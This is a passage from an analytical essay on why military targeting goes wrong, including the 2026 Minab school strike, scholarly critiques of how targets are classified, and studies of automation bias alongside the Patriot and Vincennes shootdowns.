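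A misunderstanding about Maven may also have contributed. Officials said some Central Command staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. Palantir's reply is a reasonable defence against the charge that Maven malfunctioned, but staff may still have done less checking themselves because they thought Maven did it. After the strike, Palantir added a function that searches the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the function says it has already caught some anomalies.

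### The UN's findings and the unreleased report

In September 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that, according to the panel, the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or collateral damage from the attack on the base next door. The panel concluded that US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly, which goes beyond negligence, but it did not accuse the United States of knowingly attacking children.

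If CNN's sources are right, the warnings support that conclusion, because an officer who must sign off on an outdated record has been told of a risk. It is harder to say whether the risk was "substantial" for this building, because so many records had the same warning. The White House called the Human Rights Council's work "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, but neither response explains how the school came to be on the list.

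One of the panel's findings is hard to reconcile with the other accounts. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the panel reported that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials who spoke to reporters described an old record that nobody had corrected. These accounts could both be true, for instance if a recent report placed a commander at the base and planners matched it to a building that the old record assigned to the base. But no published evidence shows this, and Washington did not help the panel, leaving three letters unanswered, according to Shalev.

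The Pentagon's own report could settle much of this. An officer from outside Central Command submitted it in April 2026, but Central Command has held on to it. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, found that leaders had also not ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which DIA analysts would review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. One US official told him that the investigation was meant to replace this stage, and that the report needed more work because the failures went back years. Cohen's other sources objected that the two could have run at the same time, and that Central Command had withheld interviews that could have helped commanders avoid similar mistakes while strikes continued. According to Gulf News, the Pentagon had still not released its findings when the UN panel published its conclusions in September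 2026. Most of what the public knows about decisions inside Central Command therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to shift the blame.

### Data friction

*Target Practice* (Lindsay, 2017) helps to explain how a large intelligence organisation could know about a school and attack it anyway. Lindsay, a political scientist, served as a US Navy reservist in 2007 and 2008 with a special operations task force in western Iraq. From its headquarters he observed more than 200 raids, which captured over 300 people.

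Lindsay uses the historian Paul Edwards's term "data friction" for the time, energy and attention that people need to collect, check, store, move and find data. The task force had a lot of it. Its file server held over a million files, about half of the new ones were duplicates, and search engines were nearly useless. Junior staff saved interesting drone video in folders under the code name of whoever they were watching that day, so an analyst who later wanted footage of a particular street was unlikely to find it. To protect sources, intelligence staff removed details of where reports came from. Every six months a new team arrived, dumped the old files into folders with names like "Rob's stuff" and started again.

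Lindsay found that this mess favoured raids over other work. The commandos wanted targets, so staff spent their limited time fixing whatever stood between them and the next target. They had well-rehearsed routines for building a case against a suspect and far fewer for checking whether it was sound. The resulting target package, a set of PowerPoint slides, presented a "bad guy" and left out the doubts and guesses behind it. Units often submitted their plans at the last minute, which left headquarters little time to object. The spreadsheet that tracked missions didn't contain the target's name, so nobody could easily work out how often raids caught the right person.

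Minab fits this pattern quite well. Putting the old record on a strike list took one senior officer's approval, but using the 2019 remarks would have required someone to search a separate system for a problem they didn't know existed. When doubts about a target are harder to pass on than the target itself, a site is more likely to be wrongly kept as a target than wrongly removed.

The comparison has limits. Lindsay's task force used drones only for surveillance, and its raids usually ended in arrests. He saw no obvious civilian casualty incidents during his deployment, though he thinks luck may have helped. He also admits a bias, since his job was to promote work with local tribes in an organisation that preferred raids. He argues that drone strikes may be easier to oversee than raids, because their digital records allow many people to review them. The Minab case only partly supports this.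 Several groups reviewed the target, but they weren't looking at the system that contained the remark that mattered.

### Kabul and the remedies

On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. US forces expected another attack and had intelligence that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla. Drones followed one for about eight hours while its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, ran errands and loaded containers of water, which the observers mistook for explosives.

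The observers were watching Ahmadi live, so no old record misled them. Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed communication failures and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for existing beliefs. He found no violation of the law of war. He said the video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before launch, though the child was easy to miss. As in Uruzgan, the observers watched for hours, which gave them more chances to fit ambiguous sights into their theory.

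A rule that intelligence must be recent would therefore have helped in Minab but not in Kabul. The simplest remedy for old records is to replace the warning with a block. Once its review date had passed, a site would leave the list of possible targets until someone had compared it with a new picture. Remarks that analysts enter in any system should also appear in the main record, under the same basic encyclopedia number. Software is well suited to both tasks, and to flagging sites where a fence or a playground has appeared. The main drawback is that an army could attack fewer sites on the first day of a war. Staff in a hurry might also renew the dates without looking, so the system should store the picture and the name of the person who checked it.

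Someone outside the hunt should try to prove the team's interpretation wrong, with access to the raw video and the authority to delay the strike. In Kabul, such a person might have asked what an aid worker's day would look like from above, and whether the observers had seen anything that didn't fit it. Sami Said recommended procedures against confirmation bias in the teams that direct strikes. Recording what people see separately from what they think it means also helps, so that "he is loading containers" doesn't become "he is loading explosives" as it passes from one person to the next. Challenging an interpretation works only if there is time to argue, but there usually is when a drone has followed a car for eight hours.

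The civilian-harm teams could have helped with both problems, because they map the civilians around a site and question the reasons for attacking it. The Biden administration expanded this work after the Kabul strike. Straight Arrow News reports that Central Command later refilled a handful of the positions it had cut, to help with the Iran campaign.

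## Are targets found or made?

The Minab school ended up on a strike list because a record about it was wrong. Several scholars of technology and security argue that armed forces help to produce the targets they claim to discover, by how they watch, sort and record people. These scholars think it is misleading to assume that targets already exist and that armed forces sometimes make mistakes in finding them, which is what calling the school's listing an error implies.

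Different authors put the argument differently, but it usually rests on four premises:

1. The categories that armed forces use reflect what they already assume about who is dangerous.
2. These assumptions guide where they look and what they record.
3. The data they collect then seem to confirm the categories.
4. Strikes and casualty records become new data, so the next round of targeting starts from the same assumptions with more apparent support.

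Suppose two valleys have 50 insurgents each, but an army mainly suspects the northern one. It sends nine drones there and one to the south, and each drone records two sightings of insurgents a month. After a year, the records contain 216 sightings in the north and 24 in the south. If the army then distributes its drones according to past sightings, it will again send nine to the north. Every sighting was correct, but the data seem to confirm the army's suspicion even though both valleys have the same number of insurgents.

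The insurgents in this example exist whatever the army believes. But the army's assumption has affected who lives under the drones, and therefore which innocent people might end up on a target list.

### Precision and identification

Officials often defend drones and military AI as accurate. Suchman, in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, objects that this claim confuses precision with identification. Precision is how reliably a weapon hits the point it is aimed at. Identification is the choice of that point, and it is correct only if the person or thing there is a lawful target. If the UN panel is right that the school building at Minab was the intended point of impact, that strike was precise.

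Suppose analysts identify the target correctly in 70 of 100 attacks, and the missile hits its aim point 90% of the time. Then 63 attacks hit a lawful target and 27 hit the wrong person or building. A better missile that hits 99% of the time raises both numbers, to about 69 and 30.

Suchman builds on the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied how engineers and officials established that US nuclear missiles were accurate. With those missiles, the hard part was hitting known military installations, whereas in counterterrorism it is knowing whom to attack.

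John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said in 2012 that arguably no earlier weapon had let the United States distinguish so effectively between terrorists and civilians. His claim has some merit, because a drone can watch a house for much longer than a fast jet can. But Suchman contrasts it with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's figures on 3,341 people killed by air strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015. The bureau's data list 52 of them as high-profile targets, 190 as children, 534 as other civilians and the remaining 2,565, or 77%, as "other". Suchman treats this as evidence of indiscriminate killing, but many of the "others" may have been fighters. The figures are better evidence that the public didn't know whom the strikes were killing.

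Precision still matters, since a small warhead that lands in the right place can spare the family next door. But a reputation for precision may make officials more willing to attack. Krasmann and Weber (2015) write that the presumed precision of drones has become an argument for bombing cities such as Baghdad and Gaza City. If an army carries out twice as many strikes because each one harms half as many bystanders, it harms the same number in total.

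### Situational awareness

"Situational awareness" is the military term for knowing what is going on around you. The most cited definition, from Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, is perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Soldiers need it to follow the law, because they have to recognise civilians in order to spare them.

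Suchman objects that the definition assumes the situation exists independently of its observers and that more information will reveal it. She borrows an alternative from the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad, who uses "apparatus" to mean an arrangement that includes the observer and draws the boundaries between things. In a drone operation, the apparatus would include the sensors, the analysts, their vocabulary and the rules they work under. Together these determine which differences between people anyone notices.

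Her best example is activity-based intelligence, a method that US agencies promoted after years of collecting more drone video than they could watch. Letitia Long, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, compared it to searching an ocean for an object that might or might not be a fish. She quoted an executive of the defence company Northrop Grumman, who said that where friend and enemy look alike, "it is by their actions that enemies are visible". Software detects movement between video frames, and analysts compare it with what they consider normal for the area. A man who drives at night stands out, but the video doesn't show why he is driving.

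Project Maven's staff labelled 150,000 images using 38 categories, and press reports mentioned an "ISIS pickup truck" as an object for the software to recognise. Belonging to ISIS is not a visible feature, so the software would have to rely on something that is, such as a mounted gun, a flag or the kind of road in the training footage. Suchman asks which of these made a truck an ISIS truck, and the Pentagon has not published the answer.

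This is a good criticism of treating movement as a sign of hostility, but it works less well against situational awareness in general. The controller in Uruzgan, who never heard that the vehicles were too far away to be flanking the Americans, needed to know more about a situation that really existed.

### Databases and possible threats

Suchman focuses mainly on how observers interpret what they see. Weber (2024), in *»Eine sorgfältig konstruierte Maschine der Gewalt«* ("A carefully constructed machine of violence"), looks at how databases supply suspects before anyone is watching them. After the attacks of September 2001, critics accused US agencies of failing to "connect the dots". The agencies turned to social network analysis, which maps who is in contact with whom. In a simple version, a person is rated as more suspicious the more often he contacts a suspect, even if the two are brothers.

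Weber writes that analysts using the disposition matrix, the US database of people to kill or capture, often followed chains of contacts for two or three steps. If everyone has 100 contacts and none of them overlap, one suspect leads to 100 people after one step, 10,000 after two and a million after three. Real contacts overlap a lot, so the true numbers are smaller, but a third step could still include much of a town.

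These searches look for correlations, so an analyst doesn't need to know why fighters change their phones, only to expect that a past pattern will recur. Weber argues that agencies search with very broad criteria, and their lists keep growing, because nobody can define a terrorist precisely and the agencies are afraid of missing one. An earlier conference paper, *'Find, Fix, Finish'* (Weber, 2016), calls the people these methods turn up "possible future targets". Even an innocent man who could disprove his part in a past bombing can hardly prove that he will never plant a bomb.

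Weber's main figures come from the US terrorist watchlist, which has about two million names and is not a kill list. The watchlist roughly doubled in six years, which fits her argument. Tens of thousands of people complained to the government about being on it, and 98% of them were false positives whose names resembled someone else's. These complaints fit her argument less well, because mixing up two people with similar names has little to do with broad definitions of terrorism.

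Weber goes further and says that error is built into these systems. Any search that uses uncertain signs will make errors, but how many it makes is partly a choice. An agency that required independent evidence before adding a name would list fewer people, including fewer innocent ones, but would miss more fighters. Weber suggests that Lavender's reported error rate arose because analysts probably searched social media with broad criteria, but this is a guess.

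Lists may also make separate groups look like a single threat. De Goede, Leander and Sullivan (2016) say in *Introduction: The politics of the list* that UN sanctions lists, besides recording who is linked to al-Qaeda, helped to create it as a coherent global phenomenon by putting scattered local groups on one list. This is plausible for a local militia, which governments may start to treat as part of a worldwide enemy once it is listed. But the list can't be the only thing that made al-Qaeda a global threat, because al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies in 1998, before the UN had any such list.

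### Uniforms and visibility

In a war between regular armies, soldiers largely classify themselves by wearing uniforms. Parsa, in *Targeting in International Law* (2024), calls the uniform the law's original technology for making targets visible. On his account, a lawful human target combines "knowledge", an idea of who the enemy is, with "vision", a way to recognise the enemy. The uniform joins the two. A soldier who sees an enemy uniform can usually shoot without finding out whether the wearer is a sniper or a cook.

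The law regulates this visibility. Soldiers may wear camouflage, which makes them harder to spot but still identifies them as soldiers once they are seen. If they pretend to be civilians in order to kill, they commit the war crime of perfidy.

Insurgents usually fight in civilian clothes. Parsa argues that US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan used pattern-of-life analysis, chains of phone contacts and the disposition matrix, instead of uniforms, to decide who was an enemy. Their idea of the enemy also widened from people who fought to include people they considered "irreconcilable" or unsupportive.

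Even a conscript knows that he is wearing a uniform and what it means, but someone in a database doesn't know which calls and visits count against him, and he can't undo them. Daud Khan, of North Waziristan in Pakistan, said that some Taliban came to his house and asked for lunch, and that he was afraid to refuse. The next day a US drone strike on the house killed his ten-year-old son, Khaliq. Khan thought the lunch was the reason. Outsiders can't confirm this, but if he was right, the attackers treated a visit he couldn't prevent as a sign of hostility.

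Parsa goes too far when he treats the legal categories themselves as products of technology and political force. A uniform is strong evidence that someone is a combatant, but the status itself depends on belonging to the armed forces. A soldier who takes off his uniform to swim is still a combatant, and a civilian who puts on an army jacket against the cold is still a civilian, though he may well be shot by mistake. New ways of seeing can also lead people to doubt an apparent target, as when the screeners watching drone video from Uruzgan noticed a child.

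Better pictures don't always settle what happened, though. Parsa discusses the 1991 video of Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King. At the trial, the defence slowed the video down and had an expert describe King's movements on the ground as signs that he was about to retaliate. The jury acquitted the officers. In 1993 a federal jury that also saw the video convicted two of them.

### Gender and race

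The claim that targeting categories are gendered is easier to support than the claim that they are racialised. The term "military-aged male" specifies sex, and the officers who reviewed Lavender's output reportedly checked little besides the target's sex. In a 2021 book on the military-age male category, Sarah Shoker argues that US officials used it to leave men and boys out of counts of civilian harm. The reported rule for counting the dead in strike zones is good evidence for her argument.

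A person's sex is evidence of whether they fight. Suppose an area has equal numbers of men and women, and 10% of the men but none of the women are fighters. A random adult then has a 5% chance of being a fighter and a random man has a 10% chance, but nine out of ten men are still civilians. Suchman (2025), in *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare*, explains that Lavender's reviewers checked whether targets were men because Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad don't allow women to fight.

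The evidence on race is mostly interpretive. Suchman quotes Lauren Wilcox, who argues in her discussion of the Uruzgan strike that sharper vision is unlikely to prevent mistakes when observers already feel that the people on the screen are dangerous. The transcript partly supports this. The crew took dawn prayer as a sign that the passengers were Taliban, although the Afghan soldiers on the American side presumably prayed too. But the military lawyer in Kandahar advised against an airstrike, so the feeling of danger did not determine how everyone read the evidence.

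Everyone the crew was watching was Afghan, so the crew could not have used race to decide which Afghans to attack. If race mattered, it probably lowered the amount of evidence the crew wanted before they considered a group hostile. Testing this would require knowing how the same crew would have treated a similar convoy of people they thought of as more like themselves. Anyone who knew that the passengers were Hazaras would have had good reason to doubt they were Taliban, so treating Afghans as all alike made the mistake easier.

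Helen Kinsella, whose work Parsa summarises, traces the legal line between combatants and civilians to older ideas of innocent women and children, politically active men, and "savages" whom the law did not protect. This history may help explain why observers tend to see a woman as a civilian and a man as a suspect, but it doesn't show how often analysts misclassify women or men today.

Measured error rates would be more direct evidence. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published a test of three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Their error rates were as high as about 35% for darker-skinned women but below 1% for lighter-skinned men. Comparable public figures for targeting software don't seem to exist.

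### Testing the premises

Military categories clearly reflect assumptions about threat, but soldiers without databases make such assumptions too. Ethan McCord, a US infantryman in Baghdad in 2007, said that the rules of engagement let soldiers attack anyone who made them feel threatened, and that many felt threatened when someone merely looked at them. Suchman, Follis and Weber (2017) draw on his testimony in *Tracking and Targeting* but decline to dwell on whether new systems are better or worse than old ones. That may be reasonable for scholars tracing how such systems develop, but an army choosing between a nervous patrol and a drone needs that comparison. The main difference is reach, because a patrol's suspicions affect the streets it walks through, while SKYNET searched phone data from a whole country.

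Looking where you expect danger is also sensible, as long as you account for that choice when you interpret what you find. In the example of the two valleys, the army could divide the sightings by the number of drones and find that each drone saw equally many insurgents in both places. It could also send a few drones to valleys chosen at random. These corrections are easy to make, but Lindsay's task force was more interested in finding the next target.

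Robert Work, who set up Project Maven as deputy defense secretary, used human error as an argument for AI. He said in 2021 that misidentification is the largest contributor to inadvertent attacks, and that there was a moral imperative to test whether AI could reduce it. Suchman replies that software reproduces the categories in its training data. The labels that developers train and test on, which they call "ground truth", may be other people's guesses. If developers used the Uruzgan crew's labels, a program that flagged the convoy as hostile would count as correct.

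Her reply is strong when the labels come from analysts watching strangers from above, but much weaker when developers can check the labels, for instance because they parked the vehicles themselves. Better data can reduce harm in such cases, and Work is right that we can test whether it does, as long as someone has established the true status of the people and vehicles in the test in another way.

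Casualty records could correct the categories if someone investigated on the ground. The journalist Azmat Khan reviewed more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian deaths in the air war against ISIS between 2014 and 2018. According to Suchman, Khan found that the military had failed to detect civilians, investigate on the ground and draw lessons, and her own visits turned up far more deaths than the official counts. This is good evidence that casualty records were not correcting the categories in that campaign, but it also shows that investigation could uncover the errors.

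Earlier strikes can also lead attackers to real fighters. Within four months of a US drone strike killing Bilal Berjawi, a British member of al-Qaeda, in Somalia, several of his contacts were dead or under arrest. Parsa cites a report in The Guardian that the contact history on Berjawi's phone helped identify other targets. One could describe this as a strike that produced new targets or as the discovery of a network. The right description depends on what the contacts had done, which we can't learn from a call history.

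### The strong and the weaker thesis

If targets are made in the strong sense, no target exists before someone classifies it. In a weaker sense, classification changes whom attackers treat as a target.

The strong version sounds more plausible than it is because "target" has two meanings. It can mean a person or place that an attacker plans to hit, and nothing is a target in this sense until an attacker picks it. It can also mean a person or place that the law allows the attacker to hit. A man firing a mortar at a town is taking part in hostilities whether or not a drone has seen him, and the Minab school was a school regardless of how the database classified it. People invented the legal categories and could have drawn them differently, but an officer's label doesn't determine who or what falls under them.

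Few critics hold the strong version consistently. Suchman comes close when she asks readers to question whether the members of a category exist independently of the scheme that identifies them. But she and her colleagues also write that they do not assume violence produces its targets "de novo", from nothing. *Targeting the ontology of war* goes further. It describes targeting as a process that repeats at its own rhythm and no longer needs an opponent, and it concludes that war as fighting had long since disappeared from Afghanistan. Yet the article concedes that insurgents and weapons still exist materially. The strong version would also undermine the critics' best cases. If there had been no fact about who the people attacked at Uruzgan were, critics could not say that the attackers misidentified them.

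Suchman and colleagues describe an attack in Baghdad in July 2007 that supports the weaker version. The crew of a US Apache helicopter mistook two Reuters journalists' cameras for weapons, although the video also seems to show men nearby with a rifle and a rocket launcher. After the first attack, the driver of a van stopped to help one of the journalists, who was wounded. The crew reported a black SUV or "Bongo truck", a type of vehicle that soldiers associated with insurgents, and said it might be picking up bodies and weapons. They got permission to fire, killed the driver and wounded his two children. The van was blue, and the people loading the wounded man into it were apparently unarmed. The crew had no effect on whether the armed men were fighters, but their description of the van helped make it a target.

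An attack can also turn people into actual enemies. The brother of one of the dead journalists later said he was prepared to kill the next American he met. If he had acted on this, the US military would have found a real fighter whom its own attack had helped to create. One man's statement doesn't show how often this happens.

Classification matters more when attackers have little else to check. It matters little for a tank, but a great deal for a man whom analysts know only from his phone calls, since they may have only more calls to check the label against.

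## Whether human review corrects machine classifications

Armed forces often answer worries about wrong classifications by pointing out that a person checks each target before an attack. How much this check helps depends on how well that person can tell right classifications from wrong ones. In the earlier example of the roads behind the front, where only 1% of the vehicles were military, the software flagged 95 military vehicles and 198 civilian ones. The table shows what remains after different reviewers check these flags.

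| What the reviewer rejects | Correct flags left | Wrong flags left | Remaining flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 10% of the wrong flags | 95 | 178 | 35% |
| 80% of the wrong flags | 95 | 40 | 70% |
| 80% of the wrong flags and 20% of the correct ones | 76 | 40 | 66% |
| 80% of all flags | 19 | 40 | 32% |

A reviewer who catches 10% of the errors leaves about 178 civilian vehicles open to attack, and one who catches 80% leaves about 40. A reviewer who can't tell right flags from wrong ones but rejects 80% of all flags also leaves about 40, but each remaining attack is as likely to hit a civilian vehicle as it would be without review. A high rejection rate is therefore weak evidence that reviewers are recognizing errors.

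### How reviewers go wrong

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) describe two forms of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong output, for instance by attacking a bus that the software has flagged as a carrier. In an error of omission, the operator misses something, such as a group of children beside a real carrier, because the machine gave no alert.

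The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting output despite good reason to trust it. This can also kill civilians, for example if the software correctly identifies a vehicle as an ambulance and the operator ignores the classification.

Automation can also make people worse at reviewing over time. An operator who only watches for flags may lose situational awareness and no longer know enough about the traffic to notice when a flag makes no sense. Operators who rarely classify vehicles themselves can also lose the skill. The psychologist James Reason described this as a Catch-22, because software takes over the routine cases and leaves the hard ones to people who no longer get practice from the routine ones.

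More accurate software can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. More accurate software can still leave fewer errors after review. If a stricter threshold cuts the wrong flags from 198 to 20, and a reviewer who has become too trusting catches only 10% of them, 18 remain, fewer than the 40 that a good reviewer leaves with the worse software.

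To correct a wrong flag, a reviewer needs information from a different source than the flag's. If the drone sends back only a cropped picture labelled "armoured carrier", the reviewer can check little more than whether they also think it looks like a carrier. A view from another angle or a list of that day's ambulance journeys would help more. The reviewer also needs enough time to look. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each Lavender target, though Kahn and colleagues think early reports of such short reviews were probably wrong. Finally, the reviewer needs to know what carriers look like and which mistakes the software tends to make.

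A reviewer with all of this still needs the authority to reject a target. The military lawyer in the Uruzgan case saw that the evidence was weak, but he could only advise. Even a reviewer with a veto may hesitate to use it if their commander treats every rejection as a delay.

### Experiments with wrong advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily people give up their own judgement. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking the places as enemy or civilian. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to say whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, which was random, though participants didn't know this. The participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

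In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants changed their answer 58% of the time when a robot disagreed. Their first answers were right in 72% of rounds, but after a disagreement their final answers were right in only 54%. In a second experiment, 423 people online changed 67% of the answers that the robot disputed, and accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. The robot's appearance made little difference, as people deferred to a humanoid that talked and gestured 68% of the time and to a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box 65% of the time.

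Suppose a reviewer checking the 198 wrong flags would recognise 72% of the civilian vehicles without the software's help, but accepts the software's classification for 58% of those. They would reject only about 30% of the wrong flags and leave 138 in place. This estimate is probably a little too pessimistic, because participants were less likely to abandon correct answers than incorrect ones.

Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures. Participants had to rely on a fleeting memory because nothing in the picture showed whether the robot was right. A drone operator can at least look at the vehicle again. The robot was also much worse than any system an army would knowingly use, and deferring to an adviser is sensible if the adviser is usually right. Still, participants deferred to the robot even though it had told them it could make mistakes.

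Kahn and colleagues used a task in which people could check the advice. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They then received advice described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn had first run this experiment in 2022 on 9,000 adults in nine countries, for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They found that people who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it slightly, while people who knew a little trusted it too much. The bias levelled off among those who knew most.

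In May 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier sample who had attended university. On the easier pictures, where all the distinguishing features were at least partly visible, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex. The cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The civilians changed 11% to 12% of theirs in both cases.

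The study can't establish that military training halves automation bias, because the cadets differed from the civilians in other ways. They knew more about AI, and they took the survey three years later, after chatbots had become common. They were also much better at the task. They got 77% right in the practice rounds, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little to lose by taking advice. But the adjusted figures take practice scores into account, so skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

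The same study reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably greatly overstates algorithm aversion. The advice was right only about half the time, so a 45% rate across all trials would mean that people rejected around nine out of ten correct recommendations. The count seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

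People may treat moral advice differently from advice about what is in a picture. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical dilemmas published in November 2025, participants often questioned whether a robot adviser understood morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of them described following the robot's advice blindly, but people don't always know why they changed their minds. An officer may also believe software that labels a truck as military, even if they would never ask it whether an attack is right.

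The participants in all of these studies differ greatly from trained crews. Crews know their equipment and can consult colleagues, which should help them. They also face fatigue and fear for their own lives, which no online survey can reproduce. Official inquiries into real shootdowns give better evidence about those conditions, but they cover only a few cases, all of which ended badly.

### Patriot in 2003

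Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software classifies the objects its radar tracks. John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on the system for decades, describes two modes in a 2017 paper for the think tank CNAS. In semi-automatic mode the software supports operators, who still play a large part in each engagement, while in automatic mode the software has a much bigger role.

On 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing its pilot and navigator. The crew's screen showed the jet as an anti-radiation missile, the type that homes in on radars, coming straight towards them. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, explains that the software's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered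 many models from around the world. The Tornado matched them when it began its descent to base.

The crew checked the classification by sending the aircraft an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not reply, probably because its transponder had lost power without a warning in the cockpit. But the software already counted a missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile, so repeating the query was not an independent check. A different type of query might have worked, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace and could communicate only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

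The inquiry says the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds. The figures may be measured from different moments, but neither leaves much time to investigate. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting would have been a bad choice if the missile had been real.

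Another Patriot unit later shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the software had classified as a ballistic missile, killing one person. US units fired in 11 engagements during the campaign, nine against actual missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, compared the nine missile engagements with 41,000 coalition flights. The two friendly aircraft hit made up only about 0.005% of those flights but 18% of the engagements, because there was so much friendly traffic for the software to misclassify. The board found that the system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks much better than skies full of friendly aircraft.

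US Central Command's investigation found that the crew that hit the Tornado had followed procedures and the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). But the procedures were part of the problem. Crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Hawley writes that earlier tests had shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but that this information never reached operator training, so the crew didn't know about the weakness.

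Hawley attributes the shootdowns partly to automation bias, which he traces to decisions made years earlier by designers, trainers and commanders. E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* similarly argues that the operators were in the loop but lacked the information to question the system competently. This fits the Tornado case well, since a more sceptical crew might have held fire but could not have confirmed from their screen that this was the right decision.

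### USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought it was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them. The ship's combat system, Aegis, recorded its sensor data, so investigators could compare the data with what the crew reported. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the data were accurate and showed an airliner climbing steadily inside its assigned air corridor. This finding is credible even though the US military was investigating itself, because it contradicts the crew's account.

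The airliner took off from an airport that the Iranian military also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. The crewman in charge of identification saw on his device a military transponder code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s, and announced a possible F-14. The airliner never sent that code. The device may have picked it up from a military aircraft near the airport, because he had set it to query that area and had to adjust its range by hand to follow a moving aircraft. Another crewman then labelled the track "F-14" on the ship's large display.

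One officer jumped up and said that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement. Later, as the aircraft climbed above 11,000 feet, the crewman who relayed information about air tracks began reporting that it was descending, although his own display should have shown it climbing. The captain's main adviser on air defence had the correct altitude on his console but passed on the report without looking. He later said of his colleagues that he "had no reason to doubt them."

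A psychiatrist and a physiologist who examined the crew suggested scenario fulfilment as an explanation, meaning that once people are sure what is happening, they may reject or misread data that don't fit. Time pressure made this worse. The captain decided to fire about four minutes after learning of the possible threat and only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

The Vincennes failure differed from the Tornado case. In Kuwait the software misclassified an aircraft and the crew accepted the classification, whereas the Vincennes crew misread and misreported correct measurements. Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as an example of people rejecting a correct machine, writing that Aegis had identified the aircraft as an airliner. The investigation contradicts this. People supplied the F-14 label, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted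 that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the mistakes mattered. Crowe thought the captain would probably have fired anyway, because an unidentified aircraft was flying towards him and ignoring his warnings. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crist's view seems more plausible. The captain had asked for permission to fire at 20 miles but held back because he had no electronic evidence of an attack, and the supposed descent was the main new information he received after that.

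The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, saw the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged that it was no threat. He relied on its expected distance from his ship, its lack of radar signals, past experience and what an F-14 could do to a ship. He was in an easier position because the aircraft wasn't heading for him and he wasn't in a gunfight. That also suggests a reviewer outside the fight can help, if the people in it have time to listen.

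### The soldier's case for human judgement

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues that people should keep making lethal decisions in close combat on the ground. He writes that a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and that soldiers work out which from the context and the child's behaviour. He argues that AI can only compare sensor data with learned patterns, and that more data won't change this.

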